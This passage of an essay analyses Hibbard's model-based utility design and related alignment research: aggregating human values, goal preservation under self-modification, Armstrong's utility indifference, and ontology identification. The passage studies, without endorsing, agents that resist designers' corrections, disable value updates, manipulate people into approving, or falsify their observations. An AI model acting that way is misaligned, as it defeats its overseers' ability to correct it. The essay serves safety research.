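The average selects the first plan, maximin the third and the compromise the second. The complete utility function is then

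u(h_m, h_x, h′) = sum over z′ of P(z′ | h′, q) · average over d in D of f(score d gives z′ at h_x)

where z′ is a possible internal state history of the model q in the future h′. This is the model-based utility function from before, with people's scores in place of a goal such as "the dogs are settled".

The common scale does not make people's values comparable. Someone who scores every future between 0.4 and 0.6 has one-fifth as much influence on the plain average as someone who uses the full range, although both may care equally. Hibbard notes that a person who gives every future the same score has no influence at all. He relies on each person's own judgement because objective measures of well-being would bring back ambiguous rules and officials to interpret them.

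Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects more broadly to giving a general AI a utility function. Ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems about objectives that cannot be reduced to one another. Hibbard usually defends utility functions on the grounds that they can express any complete and transitive preferences. That is true, and his combined scores always produce such a ranking, but the ranking may not match anyone's actual preferences. The shared plan in the table is neither Ana's first choice nor Ben's, and although it may still be fair, Hibbard's defence does not show this.

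### Deaths, births and changing values

The concern Hibbard raised in 2001 about the deaths of unhappy people applies again when the agent averages scores over a list of people. Suppose Ana's score is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.2, for an average of 0.55. If Ben died and the agent dropped him from the list, the average would rise to 0.9. Hibbard keeps Ben on the list with a score of 0, so his death would lower the average to 0.45.

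This rule applies to people who are dead at the time of judging, h_x. Today's Ben is alive, so he can give any score he likes to a future in which he has died, and most people would give such a future a low one. The zeros are also another argument against maximin, because once anyone on the list had died, the lowest score would be 0 in every future and the agent would have no reason to prefer one future to another.

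The list of people stays fixed while the agent compares futures, so the agent cannot raise the average score by creating people who are easy to please. If the list could grow, adding 98 people who score everything at 1 would raise the average from 0.70, for Ana and Ben alone, to 0.994. But people not yet born have no scores of their own, so harm to them counts only as far as it troubles the living people who see it.

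Hibbard wants the agent to update the list and relearn people's values from time to time, perhaps at every step. He asks whether anyone today would want the world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. Existing members would decide by consensus who counts as human, so that new kinds of beings could join. A group that the first list left out would therefore depend on the people already on it. (Whether an agent would accept changes to its own utility function is a separate question.)

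Updating may not free people from values that an AI has already shaped. Carroll and colleagues show that if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant guided by his initial preferences will keep him one, and will convert him back if he loses interest. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will say he wants to stay as he is. They compared eight ways of choosing which preferences to serve, and each either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful.

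Values also change for ordinary reasons. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), hunger and arousal alter people's impatience and attitude to risk, and making a choice can change the preference behind it, most often when that preference was weak or uncertain. Ana's scores would therefore depend partly on when h_m ended and partly on what her surrogate had asked her to choose. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding why people changed. Hibbard's equations don't make this distinction and use the values people have at h_x, regardless of how they acquired them.

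### Trusting everyone's judgement

Hibbard compares the agent's decisions to democratic ones, except that the voters are models of people, and they vote on outcomes instead of policies because the agent predicts what each policy would lead to. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to learn people's values well enough for this, much as long-married couples can finish each other's sentences.

Majorities can be cruel, and Hibbard points out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery survived for most of a century under the US constitution. How well f protects minorities in his design depends on the function chosen. Suppose a policy raises each majority member's score from 0.78 to 0.80 by reducing one person's score from 0.80 to 0. The agent adopts the policy if the majority has more than 40 members under a plain average, or at least 62 under the f used above. A more sharply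 curved function would raise the threshold further, but for any function that meets Hibbard's conditions, a large enough majority can outweigh one person's ruin. That person's main protection is that the others may dislike the outcome and give it a lower score. Hibbard accepts that trusting everyone's collective judgement is risky, but he considers it less risky than trusting rules and the few people who interpret them.

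Hibbard was more confident about the worst outcomes. He argued in 2012 that every sane person would give human extinction almost the lowest possible score, so no unintended action by the agent would cause it. This overlooks actions that carry only a small risk of extinction. Suppose people score every future step at 0.70, and a project would raise this permanently to 0.72 but has a 1% chance of killing everyone at once. If extinction scores 0, the project is worth 0.99 × 0.72, or about 0.713 per step, so the agent goes ahead. Many people might refuse that gamble, but the agent uses only their scores for single futures and weighs the probabilities itself. The theorem that justifies using expected utility requires numbers that reflect choices between lotteries, and scores from 0 to 1 may not do that. Hibbard acknowledged that human values do not meet the conditions for a utility function.

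Hibbard also acknowledged that seeing a future is different from living in it. Ana can look around a future village without feeling its boredom or its chronic pain. He replied that a detailed simulation can reveal a lot about people's health, freedom and happiness, and that people will generally give low scores to catastrophes they can see. This reply is more convincing for a famine than for a slow loss of purpose, and it assumes that appearances do not mislead the judges.

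The design depends on observing everyone closely enough to predict their answers. Hibbard calls it intrusive and manipulative, and says it conflicts with his somewhat libertarian instincts. He defends it by arguing that powerful AI will be intrusive anyway, and that people already accept a good deal of surveillance in exchange for web searches and mobile phones. He suggests a contract in which people consent to being modelled in return for having their values counted.

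The book also describes two ways of opting out. Someone could refuse a surrogate but let π_model observe them, and their values would still count, though perhaps less accurately. Someone who wanted more privacy could refuse both. The agent would then leave them out of its utility function and observe them only incidentally, and their interests would depend on other people's compassion.

Giving everyone an equal vote is a political choice. The same equations work if people's scores are weighted differently, for instance by their shares in the company that runs the AI. In the extreme case, one owner has all the weight. Hibbard expected such systems to produce extreme inequality. They would probably not reduce surveillance either, since an AI can serve its owners better if it knows more about everybody else.

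## Would the agent keep its purpose as it changes?

A well-chosen utility function helps only as long as the agent keeps it. An agent that can edit its own program might replace a function that values contented dogs with one that values pictures of them, and the arguments against self-delusion would no longer apply. In 2012, Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not change its utility function even if it can. This result is reassuring if the designers chose the right function, but awkward for his later design, whose utility function has to change as people do.

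### The proof that an agent keeps its goal

Hibbard describes a self-modifying agent by a policy π that returns two things after each history h: an action a′, and the policy π′ that will take over at the next step. Two equations give the value of a policy:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = (a′, π′)

v(π, ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

The optimal policy, π*, always picks the action and successor with the highest value. The same utility function u appears at every step, whichever policy the agent is following.

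The robot that minds two dogs has a program that keeps them settled 80% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The robot could install a program that gives every situation a utility of 1, but it would then have no reason to look after the dogs, and they would be settled only 30% of the time. The new program would score 10 by its own utility function, but the robot judges the change by its present one, under which it is worth only 3, so the robot keeps its goal.

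The general proof works by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy, π′, would be strictly better than keeping π*. Then π′ must do better than π* after at least one possible next observation. The utility of the history up to that point is the same for both, because u does not depend on which program is running. The advantage must therefore come from what π′ chooses next. But π* chooses the best available action and successor after every history, so π′ cannot have an advantage.

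The result depends on four assumptions, the third of which Hibbard spelled out only in the book:

- **The discount γ is constant.** Hibbard adopts this to keep the equations simple, but the result also needs it. Suppose an agent gives full weight to the current step and half weight to each of the next twenty. Today it prefers a utility of 1 at step 11 to 0.6 at step 10. When step 10 arrives it will prefer the 0.6, which now has full weight. Today's agent would gain by rewriting its later self.
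- **Nothing outside the agent can read or alter its program.** Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that for any given agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. In such a place it would pay to become a different agent.
- **The agent has enough computing power to solve the equations.** Otherwise a faster or more accurate program could be a real improvement.
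- **The agent changes its policy only for a strict gain.** If keeping π* ties with switching, it keeps π*.

Hibbard notes that the proposition is not specific to model-based utility functions. An agent that values rewards, or pictures of dogs, would protect that goal just as firmly. The proposition also does not rule out the delusion box, since an agent can falsify its observations without changing its program.

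According to Hibbard, the agent can still learn because its definition has it revise its prediction model based on its history. The agent doesn't choose these revisions by predicting their results. If it did, it would have no reason to change its model, since no other model can look better when judged by the current model's predictions.

Other work reached similar conclusions. Steve Omohundro had argued informally in 2008 that a capable system will protect its goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, makes a change only after proving that the change brings a strict gain. According to Hibbard, Schmidhuber likewise concluded that such a machine would rewrite its utility function only if the change was better according to its present function. Agents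 that demand proofs have problems with self-reference, which *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) tried to resolve. In their 2011 paper on self-modification, Orseau and Ring also had the agent adopt whichever program scored highest, but did not say what it should do when programs tied.

### Judging the future by present utility

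In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe that Hibbard proved only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Other policies might be equally good by the agent's own calculation and still modify themselves badly. Everitt and colleagues add that Hibbard's statement holds even for an agent that does not understand what self-modification does.

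They define three agents to separate the cases. The last two columns of the table below apply these definitions to the dog-minding robot and the program that gives everything a utility of 1.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Program it expects to choose its later actions | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | either | 8 | 10 |
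| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | the present one | the one it installs | 8 | 3 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 by sending a command. It then loses interest in chess. It might care only about surviving to keep enjoying its score, or it might not mind being switched off. They leave open when each of these would happen.

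The ignorant agent has no wish to change itself but sees no harm in doing so, because it assumes that its present program will go on choosing its actions even if it installs a different one. So it may damage itself by accident. Designers who treat the agent as separate from its environment will typically build this kind, unless they remove its ability to modify itself.

Only the realistic agent is certain to keep its purpose, provided its first program is optimal. Every program it later adopts will then also act optimally by the original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. It can still switch to a faster program that does the same job. This is better than punishing all self-modification, which would also forbid useful repairs. A successor might contain bad instructions, but only for situations it will never reach.

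Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that the realistic agent scores well by its original utility function, since that is what it maximises. The result is more useful as a warning that similar-looking equations can lead to very different behaviour. Hibbard's equations are of the realistic kind. The proof assumes that the agent knows what every change to itself would do. An agent that had to find out by trying could ruin itself, and Everitt and colleagues leave that case for later work. The paper also doesn't cover a chess agent that tampers with the chess program to make it report wins.

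A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the function is flawed, so it will resist designers who try to fix the flaw. If it is supposed to learn its values gradually, it has reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may even remove a built-in habit of exploring, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

### When the utility function is supposed to change

Hibbard's design for human values faces this problem because the agent has to relearn people's values from time to time. Hibbard makes these updates part of the agent's definition, so they happen on schedule regardless of how they score under the current utility function. The proposition about self-modification therefore does not apply to them.

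But the agent can anticipate an update. Suppose its present utility function gives an expected value of 8 if it keeps that function and 5 if an update redirects its efforts. If disabling the update reduces the 8 to 7, the agent still has a reason to disable it, because 7 is more than 5. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The same description fits an agent told to maximise utility within a spending limit, which has a reason to get rid of the limit.

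Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies a narrower case, in which an agent manipulates the process meant to teach it values. In his example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, an agent is unsure whether it should value cake or death and considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, because a half chance that three deaths are good (1.5) beats a half chance that one cake is good (0.5). If it asks, it will do whatever the answer implies. Judged by its present, divided values, asking is worth

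0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

so it prefers not to ask. The obvious repair is to judge each outcome by the values the agent would have learned by then. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks.

The repair creates another problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying uninformed is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking because it already knows the answer. To remedy this, Armstrong proposes a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the agent's expected belief about which values are correct. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must therefore value cake already.

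Even this is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and doesn't yet know which. It will find out before acting and can then make three of something that has a 50% chance of being correct, so its expected utility is 1.5. If someone is about to tell it that the right choice is whichever is harder to make, its expected utility drops to 1, because it can make only one of that. The agent would rather not be told, even though cake and death each remain 50% likely to be correct. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He does not know how to build an agent that satisfies this requirement, and suspects it may be too strong to be useful.

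Dewey's agent weights a pool of possible utility functions by their probability given the history. Hibbard also observes that this weighted sum is itself a function of the history, so the agent has one fixed utility function. Formulated this way, the agent has no scheduled update to block, but it can still arrange which evidence it sees, which is the "cake or death" problem.

### Paying the agent not to mind

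Armstrong's second proposal is cruder and gives an explicit formula. When the agent changes from utility function u to v, it receives a correction:

new utility = v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

The first correction subtracts the utility the agent expects under v. The second adds the utility it would have expected under u. Suppose the robot expects a utility of 8 from minding dogs and 4 from a new job minding cats. After the change, its expected utility is 4 − 4 + 8 = 8, the same as if nothing had changed. It therefore has no reason to use resources to block the change or bring it about.

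The change must have some chance of failing for "the change fails" to mean something, so Armstrong sends the signal through a random device that lets it through almost every time. The idea goes back to his 2010 work on off switches. Adjusting an AI's utility so that it doesn't care about the switch leaves its beliefs accurate. People had earlier suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the switch, but a false belief in a powerful system could have unpredictable effects.

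The agent pursues only u until the change and v afterwards. In effect, it plans as though it will always have its present goal. If it can improve u by 3 now or by 5 next week, it waits for the 5, even if its goal will have changed by then and it will never make the improvement. And because the formula cancels anything it expects to gain under v, the robot would give away all the cat food tonight to make the dogs slightly more comfortable. Armstrong accepts this as a necessary, though perhaps undesirable, feature of indifference. He also cites the objections that such an agent might neglect the machinery that updates its values, or build other agents that lack it.

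Indifference removes the agent's motive to resist but doesn't give it a motive to cooperate. Hibbard wanted an agent that would learn the updating as part of its purpose.

### The self-modeling agent

He had a second reason for changing the design. A real agent has limited computing power and should be able to tell whether more would help. Planning forward does not let it do this. To work out what it would decide with a processor ten times as fast, it would have to carry out the faster processor's calculations on the slow one, while the world went on without waiting. The Hibbard book therefore has the agent learn from its own record how its actions have affected value. The procedure has four steps:

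1. **Recompute past values.** For each past action, the agent adds up the discounted scores of everything that has happened since. It uses the three-argument utility function, with the environment model and the people's values as they stood just before the action.
2. **Filter.** If the action seems to have raised scores by changing the people who give them, the agent replaces its value with 0.
3. **Learn.** The agent treats the list of past actions and values as data, and finds the most probable program that would produce it. This program is the agent's model of its own valuing.
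4. **Choose.** The agent uses the program to predict the value of each possible next action, and takes the one with the highest expected value.

The record is always unfinished, so step 1 includes a correction. Suppose the people who lived just before an action give the two time steps since then scores of 0.8 and 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.34. The agent divides this by 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, to get 7.05, the same discounted total as a steady score of about 0.7 continuing forever. This puts recent and distant actions on the same scale, but it assumes that future scores will be like those so far, so an action whose harm takes years to appear will look good until then.

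If the robot's values tended to be higher after it acquired a new processor, the learned program can capture that connection, so the robot doesn't need to work out how it would think with the faster processor. Hibbard cites a 2013 study of chess programs that found a regular relation between how many moves ahead a program searched and how well it played. One could use that relation to predict an improved program's strength before building it.

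The same step deals with the inconsistency. The values in the record come from a utility function that the agent recalculated at every time step, so the learned program describes the updating procedure rather than any one version of the function. An agent that chooses by this program has no fixed goal to protect from the next update.

An agent that learns from its record knows little about actions it has never taken. Hibbard therefore adds a training stage in which designers force the agent to take actions such as self-improvement and self-protection, and expose it to damage, so that it can learn how these affect value. This would work for a processor upgrade but would help less with a change the agent could make only once.

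### Filtering out actions that change people

Using people's current values brings back an old danger. If the agent makes people easier to please, they will score its later actions more generously, and it will learn from those high scores. Freezing people's values at one date would avoid this but restore the inconsistency. Hibbard's compromise is to use current values and reject suspicious actions.

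For an action at step i, the agent takes everything that has happened since and compares two valuations of it. One comes from people as they were just before the action, and the other from people as they were at some later step n. The difference, δ(n), shows how much more generous people have become towards the same events. Hibbard offers three alternative tests, and the designers must pick one:

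- The strict filter requires δ(n) to be zero or less at every later step.
- The average filter requires the sum of all the δ(n) to be zero or less.
- The trend filter multiplies each δ(n) by the number of steps from just before the action to step n, and requires the total to be zero or less. This amounts to fitting a straight line that starts at zero just before the action, and requiring that it not slope upwards.

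This example adds a school to the earlier village with the clinic and the drugged water. People resent the school at first and later appreciate it. The values below are on the same scale as the 7.05 above.

| Action | Valued by people just before | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Drug | 1.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| School | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

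The clinic passes every filter and keeps its value of 7.0. The drug has a δ of 8 at every step, so it fails them all and gets 0. For the school, the differences are −0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. It fails the strict filter because of the 0.3, but passes the average filter because the sum is −0.2. It fails the trend filter because the weighted total is −0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.3. Two of the three filters therefore give the school a value of 0, the lowest possible, and with either of them the agent would learn that opening schools is as bad as a catastrophe.

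In this example the agent would have chosen the clinic over the drug even without a filter, because the people who lived just before the drug valued it at only 1.5. The filter makes a difference when people would welcome something that alters them. If the villagers valued a mild tonic at 7.5 beforehand and 9.5 once they were used to it, an agent without a filter would choose the tonic over the clinic. Any of the three filters would prevent that choice.

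The filters can also fail to detect what they are meant to detect. Once the whole village is taking the drug, a further dose makes nobody more generous than they were just before it, so it passes with a value of 9.5. δ(n) also does not separate the effects of the agent's action from those of other events in the meantime. If a good harvest put everyone in a forgiving mood, the strict filter would give a value of 0 to whatever the agent had done just beforehand.

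Hibbard expects advanced AI to reduce poverty and improve education, and he hopes this will change people's values for the better. Some of those changes in values would presumably make people approve more of what the AI had done, and an agent with any of these filters would learn to avoid causing them.

### Random choices against a predictor

An agent with limited resources may also meet another agent that can predict it. Hibbard illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by a fixed procedure will lose every round to an opponent who has worked the procedure out, but tossing a fair coin wins half the time on average against any opponent.

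In software experiments, Hibbard had two programs play this game repeatedly. Each kept a table of what its opponent had done after particular recent sequences of play, up to five rounds long in the published code. The tables started at equal size, but after each round the winner's grew and the loser's shrank, so a program that predicted well gained memory that helped it predict better. Both programs also occasionally played at random, about once in a hundred rounds in the published settings. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the memory and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices kept the contest stable.

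The runaway result depends a good deal on the rule that winners take memory from losers. But a similar result could occur wherever agents gain computing power by succeeding, and it gives a weaker agent a reason to be unpredictable.

The self-modeling agent therefore has an extra option, "choose at random". In the record from which it learns values, the agent notes that it chose at random but not which action came up. If a rival is predicting the agent's choices, the record will show a low value for each deliberate choice and a higher one for the random option. The agent then selects the random option under its usual rule of choosing the highest expected value. This requires a source of randomness that the rival cannot see, and Hibbard says the agent's situation is hopeless without one.

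The odds the agent uses are more questionable. For each action, it draws one of the possible values, with a chance proportional to the value times its probability, and then takes the action with the highest draw. If every action can score only 0 or 1, and each has some chance of scoring 1, all the draws are 1 and the agent picks evenly among the actions, which is right for matching pennies. But suppose one action is certain to be worth 8 and another is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10. The second has a lower expected value, 7, but the agent draws 10 for it with probability 5/7, so it would take the worse action about 71% of the time.

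### Agents that live inside their environment

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, found another setting where an agent has to be random. Their environment can alter the agent's memory. It keeps resetting the memory to the same state, and pays a reward of 1 only when the agent does something different from what it did the first time it was in that state. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it earns nothing, ever. An agent that picks evenly among four actions earns 0.75 on average, because three of the four differ from the one it chose before. (The paper gives the average as one divided by the number of actions, which is correct only when there are two.)

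Tampering with memory also undermines the proof that an agent keeps its goal, since every equation in the proof assumes an accurate history h. An agent can sometimes detect a forgery, such as when its memory records an action it would never have taken. But Orseau and Ring show that an environment can let the agent run for a while, delete the later part of its memory, change the last remaining observation and carry on. The remaining actions are all ones the agent would have chosen. A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. Even then, they argue, an environment could keep deceiving a reward-driven agent indefinitely once its behaviour became predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent stays unpredictable, so the environment could deceive it only finitely many times.

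Hibbard thinks the realistic case is less bleak. An agent might store keys in a small, secure part of its memory and use them to check the rest, much as computer systems authenticate messages. It would then have a strong reason to guard the secure part.

In their paper on space-time embedded intelligence, Orseau and Ring drop the boundary between agent and environment altogether. The environment computes the agent, and can change it, as it would any other physical process. What remains is a sequence of agents, π1, π2 and so on, and the value of the sequence so far is

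V(π1 ... πt−1) = sum over πt of ρ(πt | π1 ... πt−1) · [γt · u(π1 ... πt) + V(π1 ... πt)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the existing sequence into a particular next agent. The designers choose only π1.

One of their examples is an agent made of cells in a simple simulated world such as the Game of Life. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. The designers use this function to pick the best starting arrangement of cells, but the cells need not encode the function. Since the agent may have no stored goal to preserve, whether it keeps its purpose depends on how it behaves. Hibbard admires the framework's generality but objects that it gives no way to calculate ρ, so nobody can use it to design an agent.

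### Estimates in place of a proof

The self-modeling agent gives up the guarantee that Hibbard proved in 2012. Hibbard lists four assumptions of the proof that it violates, and offers a partial defence of each:

| The proof assumes that the agent | The self-modeling agent | Hibbard's defence |
|---|---|---|
| maximises expected utility | can only approximate this | designers can delay its start until the estimated error is small enough |
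| evaluates actions by applying its own policy to future steps | learns their values from its record | programs that learned Atari games this way succeeded in practice |
| meets the environment only through actions and observations | runs on physical hardware that others can attack | it can devote substantial resources to defence |
| never acts at random | sometimes does | it does so only when this has the highest expected value |

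An idealised agent could keep the guarantee. Hibbard writes the updating of values and the filter into one fixed function of the history, much as he did with Dewey's pool. It then follows from the proposition that an agent with unlimited computing power will preserve that function, updates included. In this version the agent plans ahead for scores that future people will give, so it would have a direct motive to change those people if the filter didn't forbid it. The filter is also harsher here, because the utility of the whole history is 0 if any of the agent's past actions fails it.

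Hibbard suggests that an agent built in practice should have no action that directly edits its program. He admits that the agent could still do this indirectly, for example by building another machine to perform "brain surgery" on it, so the main protection has to be that it has no motive to do so. The agent should also have routines for checking whether new hardware or a faster algorithm can be trusted. The learned model can use these routines but is not required to, because a compulsory check could become another constraint that the agent had reason to remove.

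Hibbard doubts that anyone could prove much more about an agent in the physical world. Its observations are limited, its starting probabilities are partly arbitrary, and even the laws of physics are unsettled, so a proof could establish only that good behaviour is probable. He proposes estimating and reducing the risk of failure, and testing designs in a simulated world first. He also concedes that his proposal, which combines eight mechanisms, probably contains errors, as most complex designs do.

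This position on proofs is reasonable, but the estimates also have a weakness. Designers can measure how badly a model predicts, but this will not show them that a variable meant to track whether a patient is healthy instead tracks whether the patient is quiet. An agent could therefore meet the error threshold with the wrong purpose and then preserve that purpose.

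## How does the agent find what it is meant to value in its own model?

The case for model-based utility has so far assumed that binding works. The robot that minds two dogs has a phrase from its designers, "the dogs are settled", and a learned program whose variables nobody named, so something has to connect the phrase to those variables. In 2012 Hibbard assigned this task to algorithms inside the utility function. He did not describe them, but pointed to active research on recognising people and objects.

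That research solves a somewhat different problem. A program that recognises dogs takes a photograph as input, while the robot has to decide whether an unlabelled variable in its model represents a dog. Running the recogniser on the pictures the model predicts wouldn't help, because the robot's utility would then depend on pictures again.

Hibbard allows a specification to take almost any form, including text, images, sounds and tables of numbers. Designers might specify a person with a name and address, a physical description and some recordings. He also lists things that are harder to record, such as the reputation of a business or the rate of inflation.

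### What the designers must know in advance

A matching procedure is needed in only one of Hibbard's three cases, when the designers have partial knowledge of the environment. If they know the environment fully, they can write the model themselves and so know which part of it they mean. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot describe anything in it.

Hibbard argues that other kinds of utility function do no better in that last case. Accurate rewards from an environment already indicate what the agent should do, so somebody must know a good deal about that environment. A utility function of observations has the same difficulty, since nobody can choose a good one without knowing what the observations mean.

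This is correct, but people supply the knowledge at different times in the two cases. A person with a remote control can judge events as they happen, including ones nobody foresaw, while someone writing a specification has to describe the right thing before the model exists.

### How a match can fail

The specification in Hibbard's first artificial world was "the environment variable that is not observed". It assumes that the learned model will contain exactly one such variable. Hibbard acknowledges that there might be none or several, and that a binding may change as the agent goes on learning. Together with the possibility of a mistaken match, that makes four kinds of failure:

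- **No match.** If the designers had added a sensor for the third variable, the phrase would fit nothing. The same happens to a robot whose goal concerns one particular dog when its model only counts how many dogs are settled.
- **Several matches.** In Hibbard's second artificial world, the same phrase fits two variables, r and v, which together count the steps between coin tosses.
- **A wrong match.** "The patient is healthy" may bind to a variable that tracks whether the patient is quiet.
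- **A lost match.** The agent adopts a better model, and the variable it used to value no longer exists or now plays a different part.

A matching procedure can detect when it finds no candidates or too many. Hibbard suggests that an agent without a match may fail, or may keep learning to try to find one. An agent that keeps searching would presumably still pursue its training goal, which he admits can lead to harmful actions. A wrong match is worse because the procedure can't detect it, since it returns one variable just as it would for a correct match.

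Hibbard's proof that the utility function is computable doesn't show that the agent can find what it is meant to value, since an algorithm that always reported "no match" would meet the proof's conditions. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications flexible enough to work. His example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health.

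### Binding to the sensor

In Hibbard's second world, much can depend on how the agent matches the specification to its model. The agent guesses the value of a variable s, which it sees through a sensor reading, o. When it switches on its delusion box, o instead takes a value c that the agent chooses. The specification gives a utility of 1 when the agent's previous guess equals "the environment variable that is observed".

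Hibbard binds this phrase to s, but the learned model also contains o, which could reasonably be called the thing observed. If the phrase binds to o, the agent can guess 1 at one step, then switch on the box and set c to 1 at the next. The reading becomes 1, which matches the guess, and the agent can repeat this forever.

| What the agent does | Average score if the phrase binds to s | Average score if it binds to o |
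|---|---|---|
| Watches, with the box off | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Keeps the box on and sets the reading to its previous guess | 0.5 | 1 |

Hibbard doesn't calculate the score of 1, but it follows from his rules. This agent has an accurate model and still chooses to falsify its observations, like an agent that values a green light on a patient's monitor.

Ordinary testing might not reveal the mistake. While the box is off, o and s are equal at every step, so both bindings produce the same scores. Hibbard's agent tries out the box during training and so learns that o and s are separate variables, but it can't learn from this which one the designers had in mind.

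### Carrying a goal into a new model

Even if an agent correctly matches its values to objects in its model, the match can fail when the model changes. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* in May 2011, a few months before the conference that prompted Hibbard's paper. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects its model uses to describe the world. An ontological crisis, as de Blanc defines it, occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. For example, an agent that understands classical physics may have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

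AIXI avoids such crises because its reward looks the same in every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. He instead looks for a translation, φ, that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

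new utility(j) = sum over i of φ(i | j) · old utility(i)

Here j is a state of the new model and i is a state of the old one. To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two translations should let either model simulate the other. Starting from a new state, the agent translates it into the old model, applies the old model's prediction for some action x, and translates the result back. This should come close to what the new model predicts directly:

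φ⁻¹ · T_old(x) · φ ≈ T_new(x)

A_old · φ ≈ A_new

T(x) is a model's table of what action x does, and A is its table of what the sensors show in each state. The same conditions apply with the models exchanged. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A program then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ with the smallest total mismatch by making repeated small improvements. (His printed formula also applies a translation to the sensor readings, but that cannot be right, because both models use the same sensors.)

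In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table below shows the best translation the program found in ten runs. The last column applies that translation to a second goal, not in de Blanc's paper, for which the four old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

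| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if places further right are worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Both results are sensible. De Blanc adds that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the states at the two ends, but the middle state of the five comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and usually as one of its neighbours.

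De Blanc also suggests using the method before any crisis arises. Before switching the agent on, programmers would write a utility function for a small model they understand and have a program translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. In principle, this could supply the matching algorithm missing from Hibbard's paper, since both authors consider finite models with hidden states.

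The method doesn't scale. If each model had 20 yes-or-no facts, and so about a million states, φ alone would have about a trillion entries. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and leaves open what to do if the sensors change, or if the models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths. The search can also stop at a translation that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

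The method also relies on the structure of the models and ignores the names of their states. If two dogs play identical roles in both models, a translation that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. Someone who cares about one particular dog would need another way to identify it. The corridor is also an easy case because the new model closely resembles the old one, whereas the change from classical to quantum physics is much larger.

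### Making diamonds

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) approaches the same problem by asking how to measure an agent's success. An existing measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter adds up the rewards an agent collects across many environments, so an agent can score well by falsifying its observations. Better sensors make this harder but don't rule it out. The agent will pursue the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the right inputs.

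Designers may not foresee the easiest way to meet a goal they specify. Soares cites an experiment that used a genetic search to design an oscillating circuit. The search instead turned the circuit tracks on its board into a radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

A good measure therefore has to depend on what happened in the world. Soares uses the goal of making diamond, which has a textbook definition, to separate this problem from disputes about human values. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But the environment model may be an arbitrary program, and the designers need to identify what represents the atoms in it.

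Soares thinks it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some internal structure that roughly corresponds to atoms. The correspondence may still be convoluted and full of borderline cases, especially if the model uses quantum mechanics or undiscovered physics. Soares calls the problem of finding such structure the ontology identification problem and regards de Blanc's work as a preliminary examination of it.

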